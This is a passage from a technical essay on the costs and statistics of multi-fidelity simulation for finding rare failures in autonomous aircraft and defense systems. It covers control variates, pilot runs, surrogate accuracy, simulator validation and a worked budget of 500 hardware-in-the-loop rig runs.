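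Even if fast runs took no time, precision would have to exceed $1/k_H$, the share of slow runs that fail in a direct search. This is easy when failures are rare. In the SimFusion driving tests, however, 20–40% of the scenarios in direct searches ended in failure, and the fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast, so a simple screen could save little time.

The rule ignores missed failures because it counts every confirmed failure equally. Suppose the aircraft had another group of failures, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that never appeared in the fast simulator. This would double the total probability of failure, but the left side would still be 15, since those scenarios never become candidates. Random sampling would now take 5,000 slow runs per failure, so screening would still look more than 300 times as efficient, even though it could find only 40% of the failures. A developer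 can use the rule to predict which method will produce the next failure sooner, but not how many failures will remain.

### Paying to learn how well the simulators agree

The control variate rule assumes that the tester knows the correlation, which takes a pilot run of scenarios in both simulators. Dixon, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation*, include this in the total cost. For two simulators and $q$ pilot scenarios, the total in slow runs is

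$$q(1+w)+n+m\,w$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the slow and fast runs used for the estimate itself. They point out that existing methods leave out the first term when they divide the budget, although it includes expensive slow runs. *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation* (2025) likewise describes excluding the pilot run from the budget as the most common practice.

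For the aircraft, the control variate lowers the squared error to 71% of that of plain sampling, so a pilot study that uses 29% of the budget cancels the gain if the tester then discards its results. With a budget of a million slow runs, the pilot study would take 290,000 runs and contain about 29 real failures. That is enough to estimate recall with a standard error of about seven percentage points, which gives a fairly rough estimate of the correlation.

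*Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) includes the option of reusing the pilot runs in the final estimate. This recovers most of the computation spent on them but brings back the bias from using the same runs to estimate both the coefficient and the averages.

Another option is to decide during the pilot run when to stop it. *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds paired runs in batches and projects how further batches would affect the final error. Dixon and colleagues' algorithm also adjusts, as it runs, how much of the budget goes to learning the correlations and how much to the final estimate. They prove that its error is comparable to that of the best estimate of the same kind that a tester could make knowing the correlations from the start. *Active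 Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) counts the computation used to learn the correlations in every method's total, which is the fair way to report a speedup. These methods don't help if the pilot run contains no failures.

### How accurate a surrogate should be

A more accurate surrogate reduces the number of slow runs but takes longer to run. Alsup and Peherstorfer work out the best compromise for importance sampling when both costs come from one budget. Let $h$ be the coarseness of the surrogate, for example the spacing of its computing grid. The tester makes $M$ surrogate runs at a cost of $c(h)$ each to fit the biasing distribution, then $m$ slow runs at a cost of $C$ each. Under their assumptions, reaching a squared error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of slow runs proportional to $e^{K_1\delta(h)}/\epsilon$, where $\delta(h)$ is the surrogate's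 error, so the total cost is at most about

$$\frac{C K_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{K_1\delta(h)}+M\,c(h)$$

with constants $K_0$ and $K_1$ that depend on the problem.

As the surrogate improves, the second term keeps rising, while the first falls but never below $CK_0/\epsilon$. The first term has this limit because the biasing distribution is a single Gaussian, and even a perfect surrogate would not give it exactly the right shape. The tester should therefore stop refining the surrogate when further refinement would take more computation than the slow runs it saves. This usually happens well before the surrogate is accurate enough to replace the slow model.

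A stricter target for the final error justifies a better surrogate, but only gradually. If the surrogate's error is proportional to $h^2$ and its running time to $1/h$, roughly as in their tests, the best grid spacing $h$ shrinks with the cube root of the target squared error $\epsilon$. Making $\epsilon$ eight times smaller therefore requires a grid only twice as fine.

They tested this on a heat-flow problem and a bending beam. The full heat model divided the material into 256 elements, while the surrogates used 8 to 64. Fitting the biasing distribution took 1,150 surrogate runs. For moderate accuracy, the chosen surrogate made the calculation about ten times faster than using the full model for everything. For high accuracy, the full-model runs took up most of the total time, so the surrogate saved little.

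The speedups don't include the computation needed to find the constants. For the heat problem, Alsup and Peherstorfer estimated the quality of the biasing distribution for 15 surrogates, with 500 repetitions of 1,000 samples each. That is 7.5 million evaluations of the full model, more than any rig could run. A smaller pilot study would be enough, but it would give rougher constants. They suggest reusing the constants for many statistics of the same problem, but a new version of the aircraft's software would be a new problem. They also tested the method on inferring material properties from measurements, not on estimating rare failures. Their theory assumes smooth distributions that are positive everywhere, and the ideal biasing distribution for failures doesn't meet those conditions. The general advice probably applies to failure testing better than the formula does.

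The same trade-off applies to a hypothetical decision about the aircraft. Suppose engineers could use 300 rig runs to improve the fast simulator, raising its precision from 40% to 80%. They would then need 25 rig runs instead of 150 to estimate, to within 10%, the probability of the failures that both simulators report. That saves 125 runs, fewer than the 300 used for the improvement. To estimate the probability to within 5%, they would need 100 runs instead of 600, and the 500 runs saved would exceed the 300 used.

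A surrogate that learns from slow runs has an additional cost, because every training run is one fewer for the estimate. Farcaş, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2022), in *Context-aware learning of hierarchies of low-fidelity models for multi-fidelity uncertainty quantification*, analyze this for control variates. If $n$ of the $p$ slow runs in the budget go to training, the squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma_H^2}{p-n}\left[\sqrt{1-r(n)^2}+\sqrt{w(n)\,r(n)^2}\right]^2$$

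More training raises the correlation $r(n)$ but leaves fewer runs for sampling, and in the models studied it also makes the surrogate slower to run. The best amount of training has a proven upper limit that does not depend on the budget. In a heat-flow test, the best amount was 18 training runs, whether the budget equaled about 90 slow runs or more than 4,000. Going from 8 training runs to 50 raised the correlation from 0.994 to 0.9999 but more than tripled the surrogate's running time.

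In a simulation of turbulence in fusion plasma, their method cut the computing time from 72 days to about four hours. Their accounting is careful, but it leaves out the 100 additional slow runs they used in the heat-flow test to estimate how accuracy improves with training. Those runs took longer than the entire budget in their two smallest cases.

### Building, approving and updating the simulators

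A research team often starts with both simulators already working, while a defense program may have to pay for one or both. This cost is easily left out of the comparison. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), an Acquisition Innovation Research Center report for the Pentagon's operational test office, tells testers to quantify what each simulation costs to develop. But its demonstration of an entropy-based planner like the one from Purdue counted only computing, such as the number of pixels generated and the layers of simulated weather. The planner needed 17 tests with a total computing cost of 1.61, compared with 4.34 for ten tests at the highest fidelity. The saving equals the computing cost of about six high-fidelity tests, so even a little development work on the lower-fidelity simulations could have canceled it if they were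 used only once.

Translating scenarios also takes time, because engineers have to write software that converts each disturbance from one simulator's format to the other's, check that it works, and revise it whenever either simulator changes.

VV and A adds work at every level of fidelity, and a failed validation can delay the whole program. F-35 testers needed a simulator for complex scenarios they could not stage in the real world. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that in August 2020 the program office found that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft. The Pentagon delayed the completion of key testing and again postponed its decision on full-rate production. According to Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*, the Pentagon could not finish initial operational testing without the simulator test.

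Keeping a simulator current also takes steady funding, because the threats it simulates keep changing. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the Missile Defense Agency withdrew money from a modeling project while the Pentagon's chief weapons tester was warning of gaps in the models used to assess new interceptors.

Software updates repeat part of the cost, since each one can change where the two simulators disagree. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of building and approving the fast simulator, $U$ the cost of updates and new paired runs for each software version, and $T_H$ and $T_M$ the cost of testing one version without and with the fast simulator. The investment pays off after

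$$V=\frac{F}{T_H-T_M-U}$$

versions, provided that the denominator is positive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $F$ equals the cost of 100 days on the rig and $U$ the cost of five. If the developer wants to find one failure per version, random sampling on the rig takes about 35 days and screening takes about an hour. The fast simulator then pays for itself by the fourth version. If a steered search on the rig could find a failure in seven days, the simulator would take more than 50 versions to pay for itself.

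### Public figures on defense simulators

The Joint Simulation Environment, which the F-35 program used for operational testing, shows how few runs a realistic simulator can provide. Pilots there fly simulated jets that run a copy of the aircraft's flight software. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* says the facility can run eight to twelve missions a day. At that rate, 10,000 missions would take 2.3 to 3.4 years of daily operation, though one mission with many aircraft may contain several encounters worth testing. The Air Force and Navy are spending billions to expand the system to more sites, mainly for training.

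The facility is still much faster than live flying. According to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAWCAD demonstrates F-35 control of collaborative combat aircraft in joint simulation environment* (2026), pilots can complete more training sorties there in a week than they usually fly on live ranges in a year. The Navy has also used it to demonstrate F-35 pilots controlling uncrewed wingmen.

For missiles, the difference in cost is larger. An engineer quoted in GTRI's *Applied Systems Laboratory*, an account of work at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, says that thousands of hardware-in-the-loop test cycles cost less than one live test. If the rig is the fast simulator and the live test the slow one, the cost ratio is below about 1/1,000, and a control variate would break even at a correlation of only 0.06. At that ratio the cost of the rig hardly matters, but measuring the correlation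 is still an obstacle because it takes live tests.

Equipment prices are harder to interpret. Carey, in *Lockheed Martin Reduces Cost Of F-35 Mission Simulator*, reports a reduction of 25%, or $3 million, per training simulator, which implies a reduced price of about $9 million. A test rig could cost much more or less than a trainer. None of these figures gives the cost of one rig run, so a program would have to use its own numbers in the break-even rules.

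Counting only test costs also undervalues finding failures early. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the cost of flight-testing one US missile interceptor system rose from $236 million to $1 billion after engineers discovered a design flaw during production. A search that exposed such a flaw before production could be worth its cost even if it found nothing else, while a cheap screen that missed it might save very little.

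### A budget of 500 rig runs

More funding cannot always provide more rig time before the next decision. In *Challenges in Digital and Hardware in the Loop Simulation Integration*, Valle and Joseph (2008) wrote that cost and complexity limited the hardware-in-the-loop exercises the Missile Defense Agency could run, so it had to add simpler simulations. Test schedules also slip. GAO reported that in fiscal year 2022 the agency completed only three of the nine ground tests in its baseline plan.

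When rig hours are the limit, the cost ratio matters much less, because fast runs use no rig time. Paired runs become the main drawback, since each one uses rig time that could have gone to testing a suspected failure. A program should therefore calculate the break-even point in rig hours as well as in money.

To continue the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose the uncrewed aircraft's testers get 500 rig runs. Each run takes five minutes, plus another five to reset the rig, so all 500 take about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks. The testers have already made several million runs on the fast simulator, which an engineer suspects is wrong in haze over cluttered terrain.

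| Use of the rig | Runs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs in clear air, haze and heavy processor load | 100 | Differences in miss distance and timing, probably no failures |
| Scenarios that the fast simulator flags | 150 | 60 failures |
| Random scenarios in haze over clutter that it does not flag | 150 | 3 failures |
| Repeats of failures and of runs that the rig spoiled | 50 | How consistently the failures recur |
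| Failures that the developers have tried to repair | 50 | Whether the repairs work |

The flagged scenarios give an estimate of 0.80 failures per 10,000 scenarios, with a standard error of 0.08. The hazy scenarios add 0.20, with a standard error of 0.11. The total is 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.14. Random sampling on the rig would need about half a million runs to reach the same standard error.

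If the testers drew all 500 runs at random, they would have a 5% chance of seeing even one failure. If they used all 500 on flagged scenarios, the standard error would fall to 0.04, but the estimate would leave out the haze group. With the mixed plan, they give up some of that precision to test the engineer's suspicion.

If the software were updated halfway through and the testers divided each part equally between the two versions, they would have 75 hazy runs for each. Their chance of finding a haze failure in a given version would fall from 95% to 78%, and the standard error for each version would rise to about 0.20. They could pool the results only if the update had not changed how the aircraft behaves in those scenarios, and checking that would take more paired runs comparing the old software with the new.
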